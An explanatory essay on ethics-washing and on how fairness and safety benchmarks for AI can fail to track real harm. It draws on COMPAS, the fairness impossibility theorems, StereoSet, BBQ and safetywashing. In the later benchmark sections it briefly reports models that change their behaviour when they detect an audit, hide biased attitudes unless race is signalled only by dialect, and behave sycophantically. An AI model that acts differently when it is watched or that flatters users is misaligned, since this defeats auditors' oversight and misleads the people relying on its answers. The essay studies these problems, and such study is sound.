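# Measuring AI harm in ways that resist ethics-washing: human feedback and metrics tied to concrete harms

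## Ethics-washing and what a harm measurement must withstand

Ethics-washing is the practice of presenting an organisation as ethical through statements, processes or scores that do not change what it does to people. The term is modelled on greenwashing, in which companies advertise their care for the environment but pollute as before. It entered debates about artificial intelligence (AI) in 2018, when the number of published sets of ethical principles was growing quickly. *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, McNealy and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of 36 prominent sets of AI principles, of which two date from 2014 and sixteen from 2018.

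Most of the early accusations of ethics-washing concerned words and committees. Scores are open to the same accusation, and they are harder to dispute because a number looks like a finding. A lender can correctly report that its model approves two groups at almost the same rate, even though the borrowers are no better off. The practical problem is to design a measure of harm that a firm can satisfy only by reducing the harm.

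### The charge and a reply to it

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that policymakers who could not or would not regulate technology had turned to ethics as an easier option. He credits the word "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner's main corporate example is a panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for the transfer of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. The ethics team existed but did not affect what happened to the patients' data.

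The best-documented case of ethics-washing comes from a public body, the European Commission. It asked 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI, which appeared in April 2019. According to *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, 23 of the members came from companies, or 26 counting lobbying associations, and four were experts in ethics. The group asked the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and a colleague from the retailer Zalando to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. They proposed several, including autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members pushed to remove the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text.

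Metzinger called this ethics-washing. He argued that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time" and so delays binding law (quoted in Haggstrom 2019, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). He was a disappointed participant, but anyone can check the deletions. He also called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. Industry was not responsible for every deletion. A passage on long-term risks was removed after two academic members, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw.

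Metzinger's version of the charge includes a motive, the wish to delay regulation. Motives are hard to prove, which is a reason to define ethics-washing by its effect. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, comes close to such a definition when it describes ethics as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint".

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) accepts much of the charge of ethics-washing but objects that it is leading critics to dismiss ethics altogether, a habit she calls ethics bashing. She finds three misunderstandings behind it. Critics treat ethics as a communications strategy or a cover-up, they set philosophy against political representation and organising, and they reject moral philosophy as detached academic talk about problems that need practical solutions. She answers that the critics are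 doing ethics themselves. Anyone who calls a company's ethics board a sham holds a view about what the company owes to people, and that view needs arguments.

Bietti still judges most corporate ethics work harshly in the longer version of the essay, which Green and colleagues published. For example, Facebook's Oversight Board rules on individual posts, which draws attention away from the algorithm that determines what people see. But her reply changes the burden on the accuser. Calling a practice ethics-washing means claiming that it left people no better off, and somebody has to check whether that is true. A good measurement of harm can support the accusation or clear a firm that has really improved.

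### Fairwashing and honest error

Fairwashing is a narrower term that means making an unfair system look fair to an auditor or the public. Its technical use dates from 2019. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the basic method, in which a firm runs an unfair model *f* and builds a second model *g* that makes nearly the same predictions but comes with innocent explanations. Suppose a lender's real model penalises certain postcodes as a stand-in for race. The lender then writes a short list of rules about income and debt that agrees with the real model on 95 of 100 applicants, and gives the list to the auditor. The auditor finds nothing wrong because the rules on the list are unobjectionable.

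Fairwashing needs a deception about a particular system. Ethics-washing can do without any falsehood, since a true score on an irrelevant metric will serve.

Many bad measurements are unintentional. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) retells a case that Human Rights Watch found in Universal Credit, the British benefits system. The software calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received within a rolling one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month, and the system would cut their next benefit payment. The error need not have been deliberate, and a simple test would have exposed it by moving the window a few days to see whether the income changed.

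An honest error becomes ethics-washing when the organisation learns of it and keeps quoting the figure. The person whose payment shrank is harmed whatever the organisation knew or intended, so a measurement of harm should detect deception, irrelevance and error without requiring proof of intent.

### Constructs, proxies, hazards and harms

A construct is something one wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as fairness, safety or a patient's need for care. A proxy is a quantity measured in its place. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who uses past salary as a proxy for employee quality. People who earned less because of their sex or race then count as worse employees, so the old pay gap affects the new decisions.

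Collecting more data does not repair a bad proxy. Jacobs and Wallach show why with the plainest case they can find, a person's height. Each reading from a ruler equals the true height plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height *h*. But on dating sites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more. If men add 3 cm on average and women 1 cm (the figures are invented), a million profiles will give a very precise estimate that is 3 cm too high for men and 1 cm too high for women. More data reduces random error but not bias, so a large test set is not evidence that a metric measures the right thing.

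Construct validity is the degree to which a metric does measure its construct. Jacobs and Wallach break it into seven questions:

- Do the numbers look plausible at all (face validity)?
- Do they cover the whole of the construct (content validity)?
- Do they agree with other, sound measures of it (convergent validity)?
- Do they stay clear of other constructs (discriminant validity)?
- Do they predict related facts that did not go into them (predictive validity)?
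- Do they bear out what researchers expect of the construct (hypothesis validity)?
- What happens to the world when people use them (consequential validity)?

A case from American health care shows why these questions matter. Hospitals used models to select patients for programmes that give extra help to the seriously ill, and many of these models used the cost of a patient's care to measure need. Obermeyer and colleagues examined one of them and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. At the same predicted cost, Black and white patients were not equally ill. Cost reflected access to care as well as illness, a failure of discriminant validity, and it did not predict health equally well for both groups, a failure of predictive validity. A test of convergent validity could easily have missed the problem, because another model built on costs would have given similar results.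 *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) raises similar questions about the now common practice of using language models for scoring.

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hazards from harms, using a scheme borrowed from safety engineering. A system has observable attributes, and a criterion sets the bounds within which an attribute is safe. A hazard is a condition in which an attribute has left those bounds, so that harm becomes possible. A harm is a bad effect on somebody's life. If a fraud detector wrongly flags one group twice as often as another, that is a hazard. A family that loses its benefit for three months has suffered a harm. Most published scores measure hazards, and the paper's review of 791 measures found many of them disconnected from the places where people experience harm.

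Two hazard metrics will come up repeatedly. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a favourable decision. The impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the most favoured group. If a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B, the gap is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 and the impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. A stricter lender that approves 6 of 100 from group A and 3 of 100 from group B has a gap of only 0.03 but an impact ratio of 0.50, so it looks fairer if judged by the gap and less fair if judged by the ratio. Neither metric measures what happened to the applicants who were turned down.

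### Goodhart's law

A valid metric can become invalid through use. In the early 1970s, central banks set targets for monetary quantities that had moved in step with inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart generalized from this in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

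Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argue in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that Goodhart's law is an especially serious problem for AI, because training a model consists of pushing a measure towards a target. They draw on Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of four ways this goes wrong. First, selecting for a high score partly selects for luck and noise. Second, a relation between the proxy and the goal that holds in the ordinary range can fail at the extremes. Third, the proxy and the goal may be correlated without one causing the other, so that raising the proxy achieves nothing. The fourth, people gaming the measure on purpose, is the only one that involves bad faith.

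Their fullest example comes from English hospitals in the 2000s, which had to see emergency patients within a target time. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency department. Some left patients waiting in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients being seen in under four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Faulty memory may explain part of the 21-point gap. Another part may come from patients who counted their wait from when they arrived in the ambulance, which would be a better measure than the official one.

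### How a good score comes apart from a good outcome

**The firm picks the metric.** Mökander and Floridi (2023), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, mention a list of over 20 fairness metrics. A firm whose system fails half of them can still publish at least ten good results.

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, shows that two reasonable metrics can support opposite conclusions about the same tool. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both can be right if the groups reoffend at different rates. For example, a tool might assess two groups of 1,000 people, catching 60% of those who will reoffend in each group, with 60% of its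 high-risk labels correct. If 500 people in the first group reoffend, the tool wrongly labels 200 of the other 500 high-risk, or 40%. If 200 people in the second group reoffend, it wrongly labels 80 of the other 800, or 10%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
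| Share of those wrongly labelled | 40% | 17% |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, yet a harmless person in group 1 is more than twice as likely to receive it. When the underlying rates differ, no imperfect tool of this kind can equalise both the reliability of the label and the error rates. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that this seemingly mathematical dispute is about values. A firm can take advantage of this by choosing the value on which it does well.

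Publishing every metric still leaves room for ethics-washing. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) point out in *Measuring the right thing* that somebody must decide which of the numbers makes a system acceptable. They compare the problem to greenwashing, which is largely selective disclosure.

**The metric is a poor proxy.** The care-cost models are one example. Another is a study of strokes, described by Thomas and Uminsky, in which researchers looked for the entries in medical records that best predicted a stroke. These included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records showed who had seen a doctor and received a diagnosis, so the model had largely learned to find people who use health care a lot. A firm could report high accuracy for such a model in good faith.

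**The firm improves the score without helping anyone.** The lender with approval rates of 60% for group A and 45% for group B can bring its parity gap to zero by refusing 15 more applicants in every 100 from group A. This is levelling down. Group B gains nothing and some people in group A lose a loan. Raising group B's rate can also go wrong. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite simulations by Liu and colleagues in which lenders equalised approval rates, and so kept a perfect fairness score, by giving a disadvantaged group many loans that its members could not repay. In a substantial number of runs, the defaults harmed that group more than the extra credit helped it.

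**Sometimes the system measured is not the system in use.** A firm can fairwash crudely, by substituting another model, or more subtly, by presenting a slanted selection of real decisions. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) cites work by Fukuchi and colleagues showing that a firm can fool auditors if it is allowed to publish its own labelled dataset as proof of fairness. The mismatch can also be innocent, as when a developer tests a model alone and then installs it in an office where hurried staff accept whatever it recommends.

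### What a measurement needs in order to resist

As an early remedy, Thomas and Uminsky proposed using several metrics instead of one, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving a range of people, especially those the system affects most. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria. The theory that several numbers are harder to game at once is plausible, but they give no figures on whether gaming fell.

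Their remedy suits an organisation that wants to know how it is doing. A firm that only wants a good score can publish the flattering metrics, quote the friendly interviews and choose the people it consults. Wagner's 2018 criteria guard against some of this by requiring independent oversight and a plausible justification for the choice of standards. But all six criteria test procedure, so a firm could meet them while its product kept doing the same damage. If we assume that a firm would rather improve its score than its conduct, a harm measurement needs five things: a named harm, evidence from the people affected, units that don't allow harms to be traded off, data the firm does not control, and a penalty for false claims.

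Naming the harm comes first because it removes most of the freedom to choose a metric. Dozens of metrics fit "fairness in lending", but few fit "borrowers who default on loans they could not afford", and approval rates alone are not enough to measure it. "Solvent applicants who are refused" requires a different count. Choosing between these harms is still a moral decision, as Bietti would insist, but borrowers can now see the choice and dispute it.

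The people affected can report what the firm's own records omit. The hospital survey collected such reports with a single question. Thomas and Uminsky cite the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that because nobody can know in advance everything users will experience, nobody can know in advance which metrics will capture it. But applicants often do not know that software rejected them, let alone whether it treated someone else better, so for harms like these their testimony must be combined with comparative data.

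A harm measurement should count each kind of harm separately, because a combined total can fall while a serious harm increases. For example, a benefits office's software might wrongly stop 40 payments and cause 600 minor delays in a year, 640 incidents in all. If an update changes those figures to 90 and 500, the total falls to 590 and the office can report an 8% improvement, even though more than twice as many households have lost their income. Separate counts would reveal that increase. Similarly, separate rates for each group would reveal levelling down, where a gap between groups closes because one group is made worse off. A legal settlement can also impose the units of measurement on a company, as happened with Meta's housing advertisements.

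Control over the data matters because a slanted sample can make even a well-chosen metric misleading. Publishing a model's outputs only partly solves this problem. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports a proof that fairwashing remains possible when a model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations produced after the fact and does not inspect the model. Auditors are better placed if they draw the sample from live decisions and can compare it with data the firm did not supply, such as court records, complaints to a regulator or a survey.

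Without the last requirement, a firm can ignore the other four. Suppose a false claim is worth *G* to a firm, an outsider will expose it with probability *q*, and exposure costs the firm *F*. The claim is unprofitable only when *q* × *F* is greater than *G*. If the claim is worth £10 million and the chance of exposure is one in twenty, the penalty has to exceed £200 million. If better audits raise the chance to one in two, the penalty only has to exceed £20 million. Under the Commission's 2019 guidelines, *F* was zero because a company that broke them faced no legal consequence.

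## What standard fairness benchmarks measure and miss

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a system's answers. Anyone can run it on several systems and compare them, so firms like to quote benchmark results when asked whether a model is fair. Before relying on a result, a reader should find out which part of the system the benchmark tests, what score would count as bad, whether the items are sound, and whether anyone has compared the scores with what happens when people use the system. Few researchers have made that last comparison, and most of them found that the scores predict little.

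### Where researchers take their measurements

Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 papers, and 46.4% of the measures concern fairness. Most of these fairness measures (87.5%) assess the model or its output. A team that assesses only the model and its output will miss harm that arises later, for example when caseworkers overrule a benefits model more often for one group than for another.

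Only 26.9% of the 791 measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where a threshold should lie. The usual criterion for fairness is exact parity between groups, which real systems rarely reach, so practitioners fall back on rules of thumb, such as accepting any impact ratio of at least 0.8. None of the papers traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users had experienced. The HONEST score, for instance, is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. It measures a hazard, but not how many people read such sentences or how the sentences affected them.

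The review's database search covered computing venues, so it could easily have missed studies by economists or regulators. It also ended with papers from August 2023, before most of the research on language models in everyday products. The reviewers themselves decided which harm each measure related to. Two of them coded the first 100 measures independently, and the lead author then coded most of the rest. The figures on where researchers measure are therefore more reliable than the figures on which harms they had in mind.

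A more recent review of 210 AI safety benchmarks, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), found similar gaps. It found that 81% covered only risks that were already well known, typically with fixed prompts. In 79%, the main or only result was a pass-or-fail rate, which counts a rude joke the same as instructions for suicide. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

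Yu and colleagues suggest at least adjusting for how often people make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Suppose a hypothetical model refuses 99% of harmful requests of one kind, which make up 2% of all requests, and 90% of another kind, which make up 0.01%. Harmful answers of the first kind then make up 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of all responses, and those of the second kind make up 0.10 × 0.0001 = 0.00001. The first kind leads to twenty times as many harmful answers despite its higher refusal rate. These figures estimate exposure, and finding out whether the answers hurt anyone would require separate evidence.

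### Choosing a convenient metric

Suppose an employer screens 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 50 are qualified, and in group B, 20 are. The employer could select the 70 qualified applicants, or it could select 35 from each group, taking the qualified first.

| | Select exactly the qualified | Select 35 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from A and B | 50 and 20 | 35 and 35 |
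| Impact ratio | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| True-positive rate in A and B | 100% and 100% | 70% and 100% |
| Unqualified people selected from A and B | 0 and 0 | 0 and 15 |

An employer that uses the first rule can publish equal true-positive rates, meaning that it selects the same share of qualified people from each group, and call itself perfectly fair. An employer that uses the second rule can make the same claim by publishing the impact ratio, which New York City's hiring audits report. But the second employer has turned away 15 qualified people from group A, which the impact ratio does not show.

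The first rule is not necessarily the fair one, because the true-positive rate depends on who counts as qualified, and the employer decides that. If the employer requires a degree that few people in group B could afford, equal true-positive rates will carry the old disadvantage into the new decisions. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar problem with COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending. Its makers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest and includes arrests of innocent people. Every error rate researchers have calculated against those records has the same flaw.

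Publishing more metrics doesn't necessarily help either. In *Fair Enough*, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) calculated 26 fairness metrics for classifiers on seven datasets. The metrics often disagreed markedly, but they fell into seven clusters whose members behaved alike, and some metrics barely responded when the data changed. A firm that reports six metrics from one cluster is in effect reporting the same result six times. Majumder and colleagues recommend deciding which type of fairness matters and then testing one metric per cluster. The clusters come from a small and unusual set of datasets, including one of Titanic passengers, so an auditor should check that they hold for the system in question. Either way, the auditor should look for kinds of metric that the firm has left out.

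### Why no tool passes every test

Reasonable fairness criteria can conflict, so a tool may be unable to satisfy all of them at once. The COMPAS dispute exposed one such conflict, and two mathematical results show how general it is.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered tools that give each person a probability, such as the probability of being qualified. They set three conditions:

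- Calibration: among people with a score of 0.7, 70% really are qualified, and this holds in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: unqualified people receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: qualified people receive the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates, meaning the same share of qualified people. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its unqualified members and *y* the average score of its qualified members. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to *p*:

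(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. For group A, where *p* is 0.5, the equation becomes x = 1 − y. For group B, where *p* is 0.2, it becomes 4x = 1 − y. Both equations can hold only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, both groups would have the same equation and there would be no conflict.

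Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their theorem does not cover the separate requirement of parity in selection. The employer who selected exactly the qualified people met all three conditions and still had an impact ratio of 0.4.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar conclusion about tools that predict reoffending: they cannot meet all the common fairness criteria when the groups reoffend at different rates. For yes-or-no decisions, the conflict follows from an identity:

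false-positive rate = true-positive rate × (1 − precision) / precision × p / (1 − p)

Precision is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and *p* is again the base rate, here the share of people who reoffend. If the true-positive rate and the precision are the same in both groups, only the last factor, p / (1 − p), can differ between them. That factor grows with the base rate, so the group that reoffends more must have the higher false-positive rate, unless the tool produces no false positives. A false positive in hiring benefits the applicant, but one from a tool that recommends detention can send someone to jail who would not have reoffended.

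For almost any tool, a critic can therefore find a fairness criterion it fails, and its maker can find one it passes. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the same is true of human decision-makers. A failed criterion is a reason to ask whom the errors affect and how badly those people are harmed.

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, offer a way of stating such choices openly. They ask anyone who measures unfairness to specify the harm or benefit at stake, the factors that should make no difference to it (the morally arbitrary ones, *s*) and the factors that can justify a difference (the morally decisive ones, *d*). A system *h* is fair if people with the same *d* face the same distribution of harm and benefit *F*, whatever their *s*:

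Fʰ(· | s, d) = Fʰ(· | s′, d)

If the employer treats qualification as decisive and group as arbitrary, the first selection rule passes. The second fails, because a qualified person has a 70% chance of selection in group A and a 100% chance in group B. If nothing is decisive, say because the employer is offering training places that everyone deserves equally, the second rule passes and the first fails. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't determine which view is right. It is a conceptual proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it produces better measurements, but it does make it harder to present a moral choice as a technical one. Applying it to a chatbot will be harder than applying it to hiring, because it is often unclear how a paragraph of text benefits or harms anyone.

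### What the test items contain

Most bias benchmarks for language models don't involve decisions about people. Researchers typically write pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one without, and count how often the model chooses the stereotype. In one StereoSet item, for example, the model completes the sentence "Girls tend to be more ____ than boys" with "soft", "determined" or "fish".

The construct validity of such a test depends first on the quality of its sentences. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett and colleagues, 2021) catalogues faults in these datasets, including items that confuse race, culture and nationality, and others with mistakes of logic and grammar. Truong and colleagues also found typos, missing words, comparisons between groups that are not comparable, and pairs that change several things at once. If one sentence is about a poor Kenyan man and its partner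 is about a rich Swedish woman (an invented example), a preference for either could come from nationality, sex or wealth. If one sentence is ungrammatical, the model may prefer the other simply because it is better English.

People who test commercial systems still run into these faults. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate systems built on language models. One had examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. Another reported that every public benchmark the team used had a few nonsensical rows. Anyone who intends to rely on a benchmark should read a random sample of its items, which takes little time.

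Reliability is also easy to test. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate unreliability with the case of Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with 26 years of experience. A statistical model of teaching quality scored him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, but teaching doesn't change that much in a year. The equivalent test for a benchmark is to reword the prompts slightly and run it again. If the ranking of the models changes, the original ranking partly reflected the wording.

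A third check is to score a system that does nothing useful. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tried this on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and decides whether each record is safe. Its headline score is F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

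F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested. The model o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the safe records as safe but scored only 0.702. Fairness metrics have the same weakness, since a lender that rejects every applicant has a demographic parity gap of zero.

### Whether the scores predict bias in use

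A benchmark can pass all these checks and still be irrelevant to how a system treats people. Testing whether it is relevant requires comparing each model's benchmark score with its measured bias in a realistic task.

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) made an early comparison between a popular bias test and bias in applications. Language software at the time represented each word as a list of numbers, and the test measured whether, say, "he" was closer than "she" to words for certain occupations. The paper compared the test's results, in English and Spanish, with bias in a program that worked out whom a pronoun referred to and in a hate speech detector, both built on the same lists of numbers. The test's results did not correlate with bias in the applications.

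*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for modern language models. The researchers started with a standard test of gender bias. They gave each model an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is", and added up the probabilities of male next words ("he", "his") and of female ones ("she", "her"). They used 40 occupations, half mostly male and half mostly female. Then they had the models write longer texts about people in the same occupations: bedtime stories, sketches of imaginary users for product designers, and exercises for English learners. They called tests like these RUTEd, for "realistic use and tangible effects".

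In both settings they calculated three metrics, where *m* and *f* are the male and female shares for an occupation, *s* and *a* are the shares that match and contradict its stereotype, and the average runs over all occupations:

- neutrality = average of |m − f|
- skew = average of (m − f)
- stereotype = average of (s − a)

The choice among these metrics matters as much as it did in the hiring example. A model that makes every nurse a woman and every engineer a man has the worst possible neutrality and stereotype scores, but its skew is zero if the two kinds of occupation are equally common.

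For each metric, they ranked the models on the short test and on each longer task, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

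| Correlation with the standard test | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User sketches | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation between the standard test and the longer tasks is 0.12. Anyone who used the standard test to pick the least biased model would have picked the wrong one for every metric and task. The longer tasks didn't predict each other either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18, so a bias test based on bedtime stories is a poor guide to bias in the same model's language exercises. When Lum and colleagues reworded the prompts, the results of the standard test varied more than those of the longer tasks.

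This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because the comparison with the standard test covered only seven models, all from the Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM families. Word probabilities weren't available for the other two models in the study. With seven models, even a correlation of 0.57 could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures on seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but it shrank to 0.02 on 18 models. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The study by Lum and colleagues therefore doesn't prove that the standard test is useless, but it does show that nobody has good grounds for treating it as a stand-in for bias in use, and a firm that quotes the score should have to supply those grounds.

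Research on other models and tests has found similar problems. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, ranked a set of models for bias using different, widely used methods and got disparate rankings. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined 24 reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and so influence what it learns to write. Their scores on a standard reward-model benchmark were unrelated to gender bias (correlation −0.09) and to the avoidance of stereotypes overall (0.14). The scores were related to the results for race and religion, but this relation vanished when the researchers compared models within the same family, so it seems to have reflected differences between families.

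The same model can look biased on one task and unbiased on another. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini's stereotype score differed by 0.426 between a decision-making task and a sentence-completion task about the same groups. It also found that safety training had dealt with only half of some stereotypes. The models refused to link Chamars, a caste long discriminated against in India, with the word "polluted", but they would link Brahmins, the highest caste, with "pure". A benchmark made up only of insults would count this as a success. Across seven models, stereotyping was worse for the kinds of bias that fewer benchmarks cover. Developers may be training models to pass the existing tests, though a correlation can't establish that.

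*FairFund-Bench* (2026) notes that audits of how models allocate jobs and other goods contradict each other, even about the same models. This may be partly because many bias tests are easy to recognise. The paper cites research in which models expressed positive attitudes towards African Americans openly but highly negative ones when only a speaker's dialect indicated race. Training on human feedback appeared to widen the gap. Models also change their behaviour when they detect an audit. If this explanation is right, benchmarks that are more obviously about bias will give more flattering results.

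Some newer benchmarks come closer to real use. *AgentFairBench* (2026) grades what an AI agent does on somebody's behalf, since a model can describe two groups in the same terms and still treat them differently. *HALF* (2025) uses 12 datasets that resemble real deployments and gives more weight to applications where bias would do more damage. It found that good performance on neutral tasks does not guarantee fairness in realistic ones. But it combines all the results into one score from 0 to 100, so good results on several less serious tasks can offset bias in a medical one. All these studies, old and new, compare one set of model outputs with another. Lum and colleagues say they did not test tangible effects on people, which would require research with human subjects.

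### Scores that rise with general capability

A benchmark score can also improve without any work on fairness or safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term for presenting general capability gains as progress on safety. A firm that trains a larger model can expect better scores on many tests, and if one of them is described as a safety test, the firm can advertise the gain as a safety achievement.

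To find out which benchmarks allow this, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined each model's scores into one capability score using the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models (about 71% here). They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, after arranging every safety score so that higher meant safer.

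| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answer questions about people from a text that contains the answer | 76.8% |
| Winogender | Work out whom a pronoun refers to | 75.6% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
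| CrowS-Pairs | Avoid preferring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoid guessing when the text does not contain the answer | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the first four benchmarks are hard to tell apart from tests of capability. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low, and by that standard most of the bias benchmarks they examined are not prone to safetywashing. This counts in their favour, but it doesn't make them valid, because a low correlation could also result from faulty items and noise.

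The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) shows how a firm can misuse a sound test. An ambiguous question might describe a boy and a girl who took a mathematics exam, then ask who failed. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The disambiguated version also reveals who failed, so the model mostly needs to read carefully. The designers included this version as a comparison for the ambiguous one, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind has reported higher scores on it as a safety result. By contrast, *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), which also uses BBQ, warns that the datasets give a narrow, quantitative view and leave out people's lived experience, and it limits its claims accordingly.

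How strongly safety scores correlate with capability can also depend on the metric, even within one benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that the F1 score on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, while the share of safe records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16.

A measurement of harm should record an improvement whatever its cause. If a more capable model makes fewer mistakes about people's medical records, those people are better off, whether the firm was working on safety or merely on a better model. Safetywashing is still misleading, because it suggests that the firm has done something specific to protect people and that the next model will be safer too. Greater capability doesn't guarantee that, since the more capable models in the study were worse on sycophancy. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so a reader should repeat the calculation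 on current ones before applying the figures to them. Anyone with a table of published scores can do this.

### What benchmarks are good for

Standard benchmarks remain popular for good reasons. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the dominance of stereotype tests to their standardised methods and baselines. Standard benchmarks are also inexpensive, and outsiders can run them without help from the firm that built the model, so the firm doesn't control the questions. Lum and colleagues expect these benchmarks to stay useful, partly because more complicated prompts can fail to reveal what a model has learned.

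Fairness benchmarks are particularly useful for catching regressions, which are faults that a new version introduces. Suppose a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in 52% of 1,000 pairs, and in 60% after an update. The standard error of each figure is about √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so an eight-point jump is very unlikely to be chance. The developer can see that something has changed and should be investigated without knowing exactly what the benchmark measures. Failing a simple test is more informative than passing it, since a pass may only mean that the developer trained the model to pass that test.

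The 12 practitioners Harvey and colleagues interviewed wanted to use public benchmarks but mostly couldn't. All had rejected some because they doubted the validity of the results or found the test too general for their product. Several had built their own benchmarks from private data. Half were uncomfortable with using any public benchmark because the test items might have been in a model's training data. Practitioners also struggled to interpret the results. One described getting a number and having to decide "when will this number become problematic?" Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers publish the range of scores their tests produce on known datasets and explain what a score of 0.3 means compared with 0.8.

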